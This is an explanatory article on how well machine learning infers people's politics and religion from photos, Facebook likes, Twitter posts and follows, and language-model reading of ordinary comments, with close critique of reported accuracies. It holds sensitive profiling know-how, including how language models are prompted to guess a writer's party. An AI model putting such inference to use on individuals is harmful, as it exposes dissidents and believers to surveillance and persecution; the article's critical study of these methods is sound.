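# How accurately machine learning infers people's political and religious affiliation

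## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Machine learning programs can guess a person's politics or religion from information that states neither, such as a photograph, Facebook likes, posts, a surname, or a location history bought from a data broker. Academic researchers have built such programs since at least 2010, some to study voters and some to warn about privacy. Companies and governments have also built or bought them, and some governments have used them against dissidents and religious believers. Reported accuracies range from barely better than a coin toss to above 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as the right answer, whom they tested, and which measure they reported.

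The programs are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. The label is the answer researchers treat as true when they train and test the program. Affiliation means belonging to a party, faith or movement, whether by membership, vote or self-description. Political orientation is a person's place on a liberal–conservative or left–right scale. It need not match party, since some Democrats are conservative. Researchers have also used these methods to infer sexual orientation, and those experiments have caused the fiercest dispute over whether such results replicate.

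### What counts as the right answer

A study of political or religious affiliation may measure what people call themselves, what they do (vote, pray, attend worship), or their formal membership, such as party registration or a place on a church roll. These measures overlap less than one might expect.

China is the clearest case. Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) compiles surveys by Chinese universities in which the share of people who are religious in some way ranges from under 10% to over 50%, depending on the question. In 2018, 10% of adults identified with any religion and 4% named Buddhism, but 33% believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva. In a 2016 survey, 26% burned incense at least a few times a year. Part of the gap arises because the survey word for religion, *zongjiao*, suggests an organised faith with clergy, and many Chinese people regard incense and offerings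 as custom.

A classifier trained on the *zongjiao* answers learns to identify about one adult in ten. If it is trained on incense burning instead, it learns to identify one in four, most of whom claim no religion. Neither label is a mistake, but a good score on one is no evidence of accuracy on the other. The choice of label alone can also change a national figure. Pew used to adjust the Chinese survey results with its own estimates. *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (Liu, 2025) reports that Pew then switched to formal *zongjiao* identity, which made 90% of the country, or 1.3 billion people, unaffiliated in 2020.

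Membership records are also incomplete. A roll from China's state-run Protestant and Catholic bodies would miss worshippers in unregistered house churches and followers of "underground" bishops. Surveys may miss them too, since some believers may not reveal their faith to an interviewer, as Pew Research Center points out. The labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for the people a hostile state would most like to find.

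In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) took most of his political labels from a dating website where users chose their politics from a menu. He kept only those who chose "conservative", "liberal" or the "very" version of either. This excluded centrists, libertarians, greens and people who did not know, who together made up about half of the users. The results therefore apply only to people who called themselves conservative or liberal. Kosinski also acknowledges that people judge their own politics relative to their neighbours, so a self-described liberal in Mississippi might be a conservative in Massachusetts.

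Even data on behaviour such as voting, which seems harder to fudge, is often self-reported. *Division Does Not Imply Predictability* (Kim and Zilinsky, 2022) predicted Americans' votes and party identities as two separate outcomes, but both labels came from survey answers.

When people have not declared an affiliation, someone else has to label them. For *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023), two political science graduate students read users' biographies and sorted them by party. Their agreement was 0.796, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third student settled the disagreements. A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the students' reading of a biography, which is close to party affiliation but not the same. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue more generally, in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, that these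 models predict the judgement of the people who labelled the data.

### From records to a tested model

Nearly all the experiments follow one procedure, and Kosinski's is a convenient example. He first collected records: profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, one picture each. He attached a label to each, liberal or conservative. Then he turned the pictures into numbers. Software cropped each image tightly around the face, and an existing face recognition network converted it into a face descriptor, a list of 2,048 numbers that the network normally uses to check whether two photographs show the same person. (With text the numbers are different but the idea is the same: how often a user writes certain words or hashtags, for instance.)

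Kosinski then trained a model using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight and adds the results into a score. Training sets the weights so that conservatives tend to score at one end and liberals at the other.

The last step is to test the model on people whose data wasn't used to set the weights. A program with thousands of numbers to work with can fit the quirks of its training examples and be useless on anyone else. Kim and Zilinsky trained on 80% of their respondents and tested on the other 20%. Kosinski used cross-validation. He split the sample into 30 parts, trained a model on 29, used it to predict the one left out, and repeated this until every person had a prediction from a model trained without them.

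Held-out people come from the same collection as the training examples, so measured accuracy depends heavily on who is in that collection. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) tested one method on three groups of American Twitter users. It was right for 91% of politicians, 84% of people who stated their politics in their profile, and 68% of users who only mentioned politics now and then. Even the last group was easier to classify than the average user. It came from a sample of 10,000 ordinary users, of whom human readers could label only about 3% because the rest gave too little evidence of their politics.

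Models trained on one group also did poorly on the others, with accuracy between 54% and 72% in the paper's results table. (Its introduction gives 11% for one of these tests, which does not match the table.) *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of Twitter's warning labels, shows a similar but smaller decline for another tool that infers political leaning. Earlier tests had found that tool 92% accurate for US senators and 85% for users who declared their views. It was 80.5% accurate on 200 users from the study's own data, whom one of the researchers classified by hand.

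### The measures

Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of people whom a classifier puts in the correct group. It can flatter a useless program. Take an invented town of 1,000 adults, 100 of whom belong to a certain party. The share who have the trait, here 10%, is the base rate. A classifier flags 150 people as members, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
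| Non-members | 90 | 810 |

It is right about 870 people, or 87%. A program that flagged nobody at all would be right about 900.

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Raising one usually lowers the other. A classifier gives everyone a score and flags those above a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A lower cut-off flags more people who have the trait, but also more who don't. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a chapter on the mathematics of such decisions, shows that the best cut-off depends on how common the trait is and how serious each kind of mistake is. An airport baggage screener accepts many false alarms because one miss could be a catastrophe. But the rarer the trait, the stronger the evidence should be before someone is flagged.

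The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1: twice their product, divided by their sum. In the invented town that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.48. F1 can make a model look better than it is. As a check on its methods, *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (2022) split accounts into two groups at random and had a model guess which group each tweet came from. There was no real difference to find, and accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than tossing a coin, but the F1 score was 0.63. This can happen because F1 gives no credit for correct "no" answers. On two equal groups, a program that answers "yes" every time has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

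Some studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If a classifier correctly labels 61 of 100 liberals and 61 of 100 conservatives, the correlation between its guesses and the truth is 0.22. Kosinski and colleagues reported a correlation of that size in a later study of faces, and Andrews and colleagues call it weak.

Much of this literature relies on AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against false alarms at every possible cut-off. If two conservatives score 0.9 and 0.4 on a conservatism scale, and two liberals score 0.6 and 0.2, the conservative scores higher in three of the four possible conservative-liberal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But with a cut-off of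 0.5, the same scores put only two of the four people in the correct group.

AUC needs no cut-off, and Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, show that under standard assumptions it does not depend on the base rate either. This makes it good for comparing experiments, but it also means that no one can work out from an AUC alone how many of the people on a list of suspects belong there.

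### Pairs and people

Kosinski's main figure for faces is an AUC of 72%. According to his abstract, the method was right for 72% of "liberal–conservative face pairs", which does not imply that it would put 72% of people in the correct group.

Sorting a pair of faces is easier than judging a single face, because whoever does it knows in advance that one is liberal and the other conservative, and only has to say which is which. A liberal with an unusually conservative score is still sorted correctly if the conservative in the pair scores higher, a comparison that isn't available for a single face.

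The size of the difference follows from two short formulas, if the scores in each group form a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and both curves are equally wide. Let d be the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Austin and Steyerberg derive

AUC = Φ(d/√2).

The √2 appears because the difference between a pair's two noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score alone. For a single person, the best cut-off in a sample split evenly between the two groups is midway between the group averages, d/2 from each, so the share of people classified correctly is Φ(d/2).

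An AUC of 0.72 implies a d of about 0.82 (Kosinski gives 0.83). Half of that is 0.41, and Φ(0.41) is 0.66, so the method would classify about 66 people correctly in a group of 50 liberals and 50 conservatives. The same calculation gives about 72% correct for an AUC of 0.80 and about 82% for an AUC of 0.90. These conversions are approximate because real scores are never perfectly normal. They also hold only for two groups of equal size, and few traits that a government might screen for are found in close to half the population.

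### Confounding

A model can predict a person's party from demographic traits alone. For example, a network might extract only age and ethnicity from a photograph. In the United States, older people and white people are more likely to be conservative. In a hypothetical sample of 100 voters, 50 are older and white, and 32 of those are Republicans. Of the other 50, 32 are Democrats. Labeling everyone in the first group a Republican and everyone in the second a Democrat would be right for 64 of the 100 voters, even though every voter within a group gets the same prediction.

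Age and ethnicity are confounders because they are correlated with both a person's appearance in a photograph and their party, which creates a link between the two. When someone deliberately uses such a feature in place of the trait itself, the feature is a proxy, such as a surname used to infer religion.

The invented figure of 64% is close to what real data show. Kim and Zilinsky found that age, gender, race, education and income together correctly predicted 63.4% of Americans' party identities and 63.9% of their votes, averaged over surveys from 1952 to 2020. Adding religion, work, marital status and similar facts raised both to about 67%. These are shares of people, so they should be compared with the 66% for faces, not the 72%. The comparison is rough because party and political orientation are different things and the samples differ. Still, if a face classifier is no more accurate than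 a prediction from basic demographics, it is unclear whether it detects anything beyond those demographics.

One remedy is to compare only people who share the suspected confounders. Kosinski recalculated his results for pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity, and most of the accuracy remained. But matching deals only with the confounders that researchers have thought of. Andrews and colleagues describe a study whose researchers claimed to recognise criminals from identity photographs. In the few examples they published, the convicted men wore dark T-shirts, while the law-abiding men wore suit jackets and smiled.

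### Dangerous because they work, or because people believe they do?

Kosinski presents his results as a warning, because faces are hard to hide and people can be photographed without their consent. He used a freely available network to show what existing tools could do, and he expects accuracy to rise with better images and purpose-built models. He thinks it hardly matters for privacy whether the predictions rely on facial structure or on how people pose, because few people could keep disguising either one.

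Andrews and colleagues do not dispute that the classifiers score well on held-out people, but they deny that a high score reveals anything about character or its causes. They expect harm, including false imprisonment, when institutions act as if it did. They cite a product, marketed to defence contractors, whose makers claim that it can detect terrorism, paedophilia and "bingo playing". Such products could plausibly find buyers, because the belief that faces reveal character is very old. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* traces it from Aristotle to late nineteenth-century Britain, where official guidance encouraged teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by whether they looked "stupid or bright".

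The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Part of their disagreement is about whether a pattern found in one collection of records holds for people outside it, which experiments can answer. The rest depends on who is using the classifier. If a third of the people on a list are misclassified, a campaign that sends them leaflets wastes some postage and may still benefit overall, but a police force that detains people from the same list locks up those who were misclassified.

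## Facebook likes and Twitter accounts

Eight years before his study of faces, Kosinski ran a similar experiment on Facebook likes, which were public by default at the time. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) reported that likes could predict politics, religion, sexual orientation and other things that people usually assume to be private. Other researchers worked on Twitter (now X), where most posts and follow lists were open to anyone. Outsiders can no longer collect such records so freely, and the experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still good evidence of how quickly accuracy falls when a classifier is applied to people who don't advertise their views.

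### The 2013 likes study

The data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who used myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. They had an average of 170 likes each and a median of 68. The researchers arranged these likes in a table with one row per user and one column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. A cell held 1 if the user had liked that thing and 0 if not. About 10 million of the table's roughly 3.3 billion cells (0.3%) held a 1.

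A model with a separate weight for every column could easily fit the quirks of its training examples. The researchers therefore compressed the table first, using singular value decomposition, a technique that finds sets of likes that tend to occur together and describes each user as a mixture of those patterns. Suppose, to invent an example, that people who like one country singer often like several others and a brand of pickup truck. One component might capture that pattern, and a user who had liked two of the singers would score high on it without ever having liked the truck. Kosinski and colleagues kept the 100 components that captured the most variation, so each user became 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. (For sexual orientation they kept 30, because they had fewer labelled users.)

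They then fed these numbers into a logistic regression, which for politics has the form

P(Democrat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁C₁ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀)).

Here a is a constant and b₁ to b₁₀₀ are the weights. The researchers tested the model by cross-validation in ten parts.

The labels for politics and religion came from what users had entered in their Facebook profiles. For sexual orientation, the researchers counted users as gay if their "interested in" field listed only their own sex. The paper describes the political label inconsistently, as "Liberal" or "Conservative" in its methods but as Democrat or Republican in its results.

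The AUC was 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans and 0.82 for Christians and Muslims. It was 0.88 for gay and heterosexual men, but 0.75 for lesbian and heterosexual women. The "85% of cases" in the abstract again refers to pairs of one Democrat and one Republican, not to individual people. In an evenly split group of 100 people, about 77 would be classified correctly at an AUC of 0.85, and about 74 at 0.82.

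Even 77% is well above the 63% to 67% that Kim and Zilinsky got from demographics, so likes probably contain more than demographic information. It is hard to say how much more, because likes also predicted whether a user was Black or white (AUC 0.95), whether they were male or female (AUC 0.93), and their age (correlation 0.75). Kosinski and colleagues did not repeat the political test on pairs of people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, as Kosinski later did with faces.

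### Who was missing

Only 9,752 of the volunteers (17%) had a political label that the researchers could use, and 18,833 (32%) had a usable religious label, which was "Christian" for 90% of them. The rest had left the field blank or entered something other than the two options being compared. The test of religion therefore included no Jews, Hindus or atheists, and no Christians or Muslims who kept their faith off their profiles. The test's accuracy for that last group, which would matter most to someone looking for hidden believers, is unknown.

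The volunteers were also young, with an average age of 25.6, and 62% were women. All of them used myPersonality, and they may have differed from other Facebook users in how freely they clicked "like" and how much of their profiles they filled in. Both would affect how easy they were to classify.

### Many weak clues

Kosinski and colleagues tested how accuracy depended on the amount of data by taking 500 users with at least 300 likes each and making predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 likes. Predictions from a single random like were better than guessing, and each additional like helped less than the one before. The researchers plotted this only for gender, age and openness (a personality trait), so the curve doesn't show how many likes it takes to predict party or faith. *Parsimonious data*, a 2017 study of multiparty systems, later reported that a single like can predict how someone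 votes.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign. The model relied mostly on less informative but far more common likes, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, both of which were moderately indicative of being gay.

Several weak clues can together be strong evidence because their effects multiply. If ten unrelated likes are each 1.2 times as common among Democrats as among Republicans, having all ten multiplies the odds that someone is a Democrat by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. Real likes tend to occur together, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, this effect is why Kosinski and colleagues warned that avoiding explicitly gay content might not be enough to keep one's orientation private. They also warned that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life even when they are wrong.

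The point may not extend to politics, for which the paper has no figure like the 5%. Many people like the pages of politicians they support, and Kosinski and colleagues mention "Barack Obama" as a like obviously connected to being a Democrat. Some of the 0.85 may come from users who had more or less announced their party.

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a different personality-quiz app. The 2013 study is often mentioned in connection with the scandal, but it tested only prediction, not whether advertising based on such profiles changes votes. In *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting*, a study of the 2025 German election, Repp (2026) argues that associating political targeting with Cambridge Analytica and data-heavy voter profiling is increasingly outdated, particularly where regulation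 is tight.

### From politicians to ordinary users

By 2013 several teams had reported inferring Twitter users' politics with more than 90% accuracy, and the highest figure was 95%. Cohen and Ruths argued that these numbers were far too high for ordinary users. Ruths had co-authored one of these papers, which reported 93%.

The test subjects were easier to classify than most users. Researchers need users whose politics are already known, and the easiest to find are politicians, people who have listed themselves as Democrats or Republicans in an online directory, and people who state their politics in their profile. All of them are likely to post about politics often and in their own side's vocabulary, so a classifier that does well on them may do worse on people who rarely mention politics.

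Cohen and Ruths therefore built test groups with different levels of political engagement: 397 politicians, 1,837 users with declared politics, and a "modest" group who mentioned politics but had no party label in their profiles. To select the modest group, the researchers took up to ten tweets from each potential member, choosing tweets with political hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. Five paid online workers judged whether the person was a Republican or a Democrat, and the researchers kept only users for whom at least three workers agreed on a party. This left 262 people according to the paper's table, or 327 according to its text.

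The neutral hashtags were important. If the researchers had picked users by partisan hashtags, every Democrat in the group would have tweeted a Democratic one, and the classifier could have identified Democrats by those hashtags alone.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 91% for politicians to 84% for declared partisans and 68% for the modest users ("barely 65%" in the abstract). These figures understate the decline because the party split differed between groups. Of the modest users in the table, 60% were Democrats, so labeling everyone a Democrat would have been right 60% of the time, and the classifier did only 8 percentage points better. By the same comparison, it gained 40 points for politicians and 31 for declared partisans.

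The paper's word counts suggest why. The hashtag #obama was the most common among politicians but ranked 147th among declared partisans and 568th among modest users. Strongly partisan hashtags appeared in 44% of politicians' tweets but 24% of modest users'. The topics associated with Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 61% among modest users, compared with 37% among politicians.

One weakness of the study is that the modest users did not state their own politics. Workers labeled each user based on their impressions from at most ten tweets, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been the workers' errors.

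### Asking people directly

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, avoided this weakness by using a survey. They paid 3,938 American Twitter users three dollars each to answer questions, including where they placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They dropped 399 who chose "apathetic" or "other", and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each participant.

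For comparison, they also collected data on 13,651 users chosen in the style of earlier research. A user counted as liberal if they followed four prominent liberal politicians and none of four conservative ones, and as conservative if they did the reverse. The researchers then trained and tested classifiers on how often people used 234 political terms. The last column converts each AUC as before.

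| Groups compared | AUC | Approximate share correct in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of one side's politicians only | 0.97 | 91% |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.79 | 71% |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.68 | 63% |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.59 | 56% |

The classifier did little better than chance on moderates. With general vocabulary instead of political terms, the AUC was 0.58. When a model had to choose among all seven positions, its best accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Most of the wrong guesses were within one point of the correct position.

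This is probably because most people write very little about politics. Political words made up 2.6% to 3% of everything written by users who followed only one side's politicians, compared with about 0.8% for survey participants at either end of the scale and 0.36% for those in the middle. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues conclude that calling oneself very liberal or very conservative is more a sign of political engagement than of political views.

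Religion also served as a proxy for politics in their results. The words that best distinguished very conservative users from very liberal ones included "god", "praying" and "church". A model that relies on such words will tend to rate devout liberals as more conservative than they are.

This is the better of the two Twitter studies for judging how accurately people can be classified from text, because participants labelled themselves and did not need to have posted about politics to be included. The sample is still selective, since it includes only people willing to share their Twitter handle for three dollars, but I see no strong reason to think that this made them unusually hard to classify.

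### Whom people follow

Someone who never posts about politics may still follow politicians. Cohen and Ruths suggested that such behaviour might predict ordinary users' political affiliation better than text does. In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, Barberá (2015) built a model on the assumption that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. Researchers still rely on this assumption, for instance in *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025).

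Barberá's model places users and political accounts on the same left–right line. If user i stands at θᵢ and political account j at φⱼ, then

P(i follows j) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)².

Here αⱼ is the account's popularity, included because many people of all opinions follow a president, and βᵢ is the user's interest in politics. The constant γ sets how much distance matters. If α + β is 1 and γ is 1, a user half a unit away from a politician has a 68% chance of following them, and a user two units away has a 5% chance. None of these quantities is known in advance, so the computer searches for the values that best fit the observed follows, starting with 10,000 users who follow at least ten political accounts. It can then use the politicians' estimated positions to estimate those of all other users.

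The estimates agreed closely with other evidence. For members of Congress, their correlation with positions calculated from votes was about 0.95, though within each party it was only 0.55 to 0.61. Barberá also matched 2,707 users by name and place to public records of campaign donations. Of those to the left of the median voter, 98% had given to Democrats, and 90% of those to the right had given to Republicans, so the estimates matched the party of about 95% of donors overall. In Ohio, where Barberá matched 2,462 users to the voter register, the estimates placed most registered Republicans to the right of most registered Democrats.

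But donors are hardly typical voters, and Barberá had already removed most users who said little about politics. Nearly 33 million accounts followed at least one of the study's 318 American political accounts, and filtering left 301,537 of them, less than 1%. Many of the removed accounts were inactive, automated or abroad, but the filters also excluded anyone who followed fewer than three political accounts or had mentioned Obama or Romney fewer than three times in the three months before the 2012 election.

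The method was less reliable outside the United States. In Britain it placed the Liberal Democrats in almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time, and in Germany it placed Die Linke closer to the centre than experts did. Barberá suggests that a single dimension is too simple for countries where economic and social views are less closely linked than in America.

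In the most recent large check, *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025), Brown, Ventura and colleagues linked nearly a million Twitter users to American voter files by name and location and scored them with a simplified version of Barberá's method. Of the Democrats, 90% scored below −0.35, and 90% of the Republicans scored above 0.04, so any cut-off between those two numbers would put at least 90% of each party on the correct side. That is much more accurate than any text-based method was with survey participants, and the Twitter users were not only donors or activists.

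There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. First, Brown and colleagues were studying echo chambers, not testing a classifier. Second, only 30 states and Washington, D.C. record a party when people register to vote. For other voters, the label was itself an estimate, based on a data vendor's model or on age, gender, race and how the neighbourhood voted, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a registration.

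The other reason is that a user had to follow at least three of the politicians and political organisations on the researchers' list to get a score. This excludes people who follow none, including some who post about politics. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* started from users who had shared false political stories, and still had to drop those who followed no political accounts. So the 90% applies only to Democrats and Republicans who follow politics on Twitter.

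### After the data closed

Brown and colleagues collected their follow lists in February 2023. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* notes that in May of that year Twitter closed the interface that had given eligible researchers free access to its data. Facebook had already cut back what outside apps could collect after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. These changes restrict outsiders, but the companies still have the records, and Facebook's own advertising system has assigned political labels to users.

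*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, still names text and networks such as follow lists as the two main sources for estimating individual users' politics. Newer work also uses retweets. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) fits a model much like Barberá's to retweets instead of follows, and for 32,000 users the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.91 with scores based on follows. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) gives users separate scores for the media outlets and the politicians they retweeted around the 2020 election.

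*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) uses an even simpler method. Each news site gets a score from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right), and an account's leaning is the average score of the links it has shared. For example, an account that shared two links to a left-wing site (−0.66) and one to a centrist site (0) would score −0.44.

Such scores describe behaviour, and people share articles for many reasons, including to complain about them. The correlation of 0.91 shows that retweets and follows give similar results, but not that either matches what people would say if asked. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) infers leanings from how people rated notes attached to posts on X, and describes the result as a proxy for partisan bias in that behaviour, not a measure of declared belief. It required at least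 30 ratings per person, so it too excluded the least active users.

Language models may reduce the need for special access to data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) applies them to ordinary discussion, and *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gives them only an X username and lets them look up the rest.

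## Language models reading ordinary online posts

Most of the classifiers described so far needed training data from hundreds or thousands of people whose politics the researchers already knew. A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, can classify people without such data. Anyone can paste a stranger's comments into one and ask which party the writer supports.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied what a language model could infer about the author of a text it was given. Earlier research on language models and privacy had mostly examined whether models repeat personal data from their training text. They concluded that models could infer personal attributes on a scale that nobody had managed before, and that anonymising the text did not prevent it. The method needs little skill. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute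 Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from theirs. The prompt presents one author's Reddit comments as a guessing game and asks the model to reason step by step, then give its three best guesses.

### Guesses from a single text

The most detailed test for politics is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to infer the political alignment of users of two websites. Llama-3.1-8B is small enough to run on a personal computer.

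The first website was Debate.org, whose members argued with each other in public between 2007 and 2018. The researchers used the 3,511 debaters (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats) who had named a party in their profiles. They treated everything a person wrote in one debate as one text. Whoever started a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, such as politics, religion or music.

Reddit users do not list a party, so the researchers inferred it from whether they commented in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They collected comments on each forum's most popular posts, dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average score (more downvotes than upvotes), and drew 1,000 of the remaining users from each forum. They labelled the r/Conservative users Republican and the r/democrats users Democratic. Then they downloaded up to 100 recent comments by each user, discarded those from the two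 partisan forums, and combined each user's comments in the same forum into one text. This left 1,992 users and 45,960 texts. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 categories, using the forums' own descriptions.

The models read one text at a time. For each, they had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic", with no "can't tell" option, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

Lee and colleagues report a macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for identifying Republicans and for identifying Democrats. A program that always gives the same answer can score well on ordinary F1, but on two equal groups its macro F1 is only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. With equal groups, macro F1 is usually close to the share of correct answers.

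GPT-4o scored 0.647 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.624 on single texts from Reddit. Llama scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit, where it was barely better than chance.

GPT-4o's confidence ratings were a useful guide to its performance. Its score was about 0.5 where it gave the lowest rating and above 0.8 where it gave the highest. Most Reddit texts got low ratings, probably because the comments were short and casual.

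### Pooling the guesses

A user who has written 20 texts gets 20 guesses, and Lee and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- Majority vote counts every guess equally.
- The confidence-weighted average gives each guess a weight equal to its rating.
- The maximum-confidence rule takes a majority vote among the texts with the user's highest rating and ignores the rest.

Suppose a model guesses "Democratic" for three of a user's texts, with confidence ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and "Republican" for two others, with ratings of 4 and 5. The majority vote is Democratic, but the weighted average is Republican because the Republican guesses have 9 of the 13 points. The maximum-confidence rule also gives Republican, based only on the text rated 5.

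The maximum-confidence rule did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text. With it, GPT-4o got these scores:

| | One non-political text | All of a user's non-political texts | All of a user's political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

The paper's Reddit figure of 0.799 is for "non-political" texts, which only meant texts from outside the politics category. On Reddit, the category depended on a forum's description, regardless of what its users wrote there. The forums that counted as non-political included r/MarchAgainstNazis (filed under society), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (philosophy) and r/FOXNEWS (news). The figure therefore may not show that people's politics are almost as visible when they discuss other things as when they discuss politics.

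Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise political texts, used it to remove stray ones from the non-political set, and repeated the test on half of the users. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit and from 0.685 to 0.670 on Debate.org. The classifier was poor at telling political texts from others on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673, so it must have missed some, and the score for Reddit texts with no politics in them could be lower than 0.722. Llama, the smaller model, scored 0.745 on the same filtered texts once its guesses were pooled, no worse than GPT-4o.

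The large gain from pooling guesses did not come from errors canceling out in a majority vote. On the filtered Reddit texts, majority voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.578 to 0.613, while the maximum-confidence rule raised it to 0.722. If 21 guesses were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them would be right about 83% of the time.

The model's guesses about one person are not independent, because it will repeatedly misjudge someone who writes in an unusual way for their party. Most texts also contain no evidence of the writer's party, so guesses based on them add only noise. Most of the gain in accuracy came from finding the few texts that did contain evidence. On average, the maximum-confidence rule used 2.4 of a Reddit user's 21 non-political texts. People who write more are therefore easier to classify mainly because they are more likely to have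 written something that reveals their party.

### Topics and words

The models inferred people's affiliation much more accurately from some topics than from others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from texts about religion, almost as high as from texts about politics. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) came next. Sports, music, fashion and films were much less informative. The ranking of topics was similar for both models and on both websites. GPT-4o's topic scores on Debate.org and Reddit had a correlation of 0.67.

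Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why scores differed between topics. Scores tended to be higher for topics whose texts were similar in meaning to political ones, and for topics whose participants also took part in political debates. The two reasons are hard to separate, since people who often argue about politics may also use political vocabulary when they discuss their health.

To identify informative words, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a category that contained a given word. "Penny", "foods" and "car" had low averages, while "tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high ones, as did "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. These averages show which words occur in texts that the model classified with confidence, but testing whether the words caused that confidence would require deleting them and running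 the model again.

Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "EV" far more than Republicans did, so even a program that only counts words could use those terms to infer a writer's party. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so to learn anything from those words, a program has to consider what the writer thinks about the issue. Language models can do this much better than older classifiers.

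### Trained classifiers and human readers

The comparison with older methods fits that explanation. Lee and colleagues trained ten conventional classifiers on 80% of the texts from each website and tested them on the rest. On single political texts, GPT-4o scored well above the best of them, with 0.711 against 0.623 on Debate.org and 0.776 against 0.659 on Reddit. On single non-political texts, it scored only slightly higher, with 0.619 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.606 against 0.579 on Reddit. GPT-4o's main advantage on non-political texts was that it needed no labelled examples.

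When the researchers allowed each debater at most ten texts, the best conventional classifier's score on non-political texts fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. The classifier may have relied partly on recognising prolific debaters, or it may have needed the extra examples.

GPT-4o's lead was larger when the guesses were pooled by user, but this comparison was not quite fair. Lee and colleagues used only majority voting for the conventional classifiers, on the grounds that these produce no confidence scores. Logistic regression, one of the methods they used, does produce a probability for every text, and they could have used it as a weight. With majority voting on both sides, GPT-4o's lead on non-political Reddit texts was small, 0.642 against 0.619. (These scores are lower than those in the table above, probably because each test covered only a fifth of the data and left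 fewer texts per user to pool.)

The paper does not compare the models with human readers doing the same task. To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, or 92% when they decided by majority, which suggests that most of the labels were correct. Their task differed from the models' because the comments came from r/Conservative and r/democrats, which the models were not given, and the readers also had the title of the post.

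### Committed partisans

All of these scores apply to people who had already taken a side. The Debate.org users had put a party in their profiles, and the Reddit users had commented in a partisan forum without being voted down. Most commenters met that standard (89% in r/Conservative and 96% in r/democrats). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their politics. Earlier Twitter classifiers did far worse on ordinary users than on declared partisans, and there is little reason to expect language models to avoid the same drop in accuracy.

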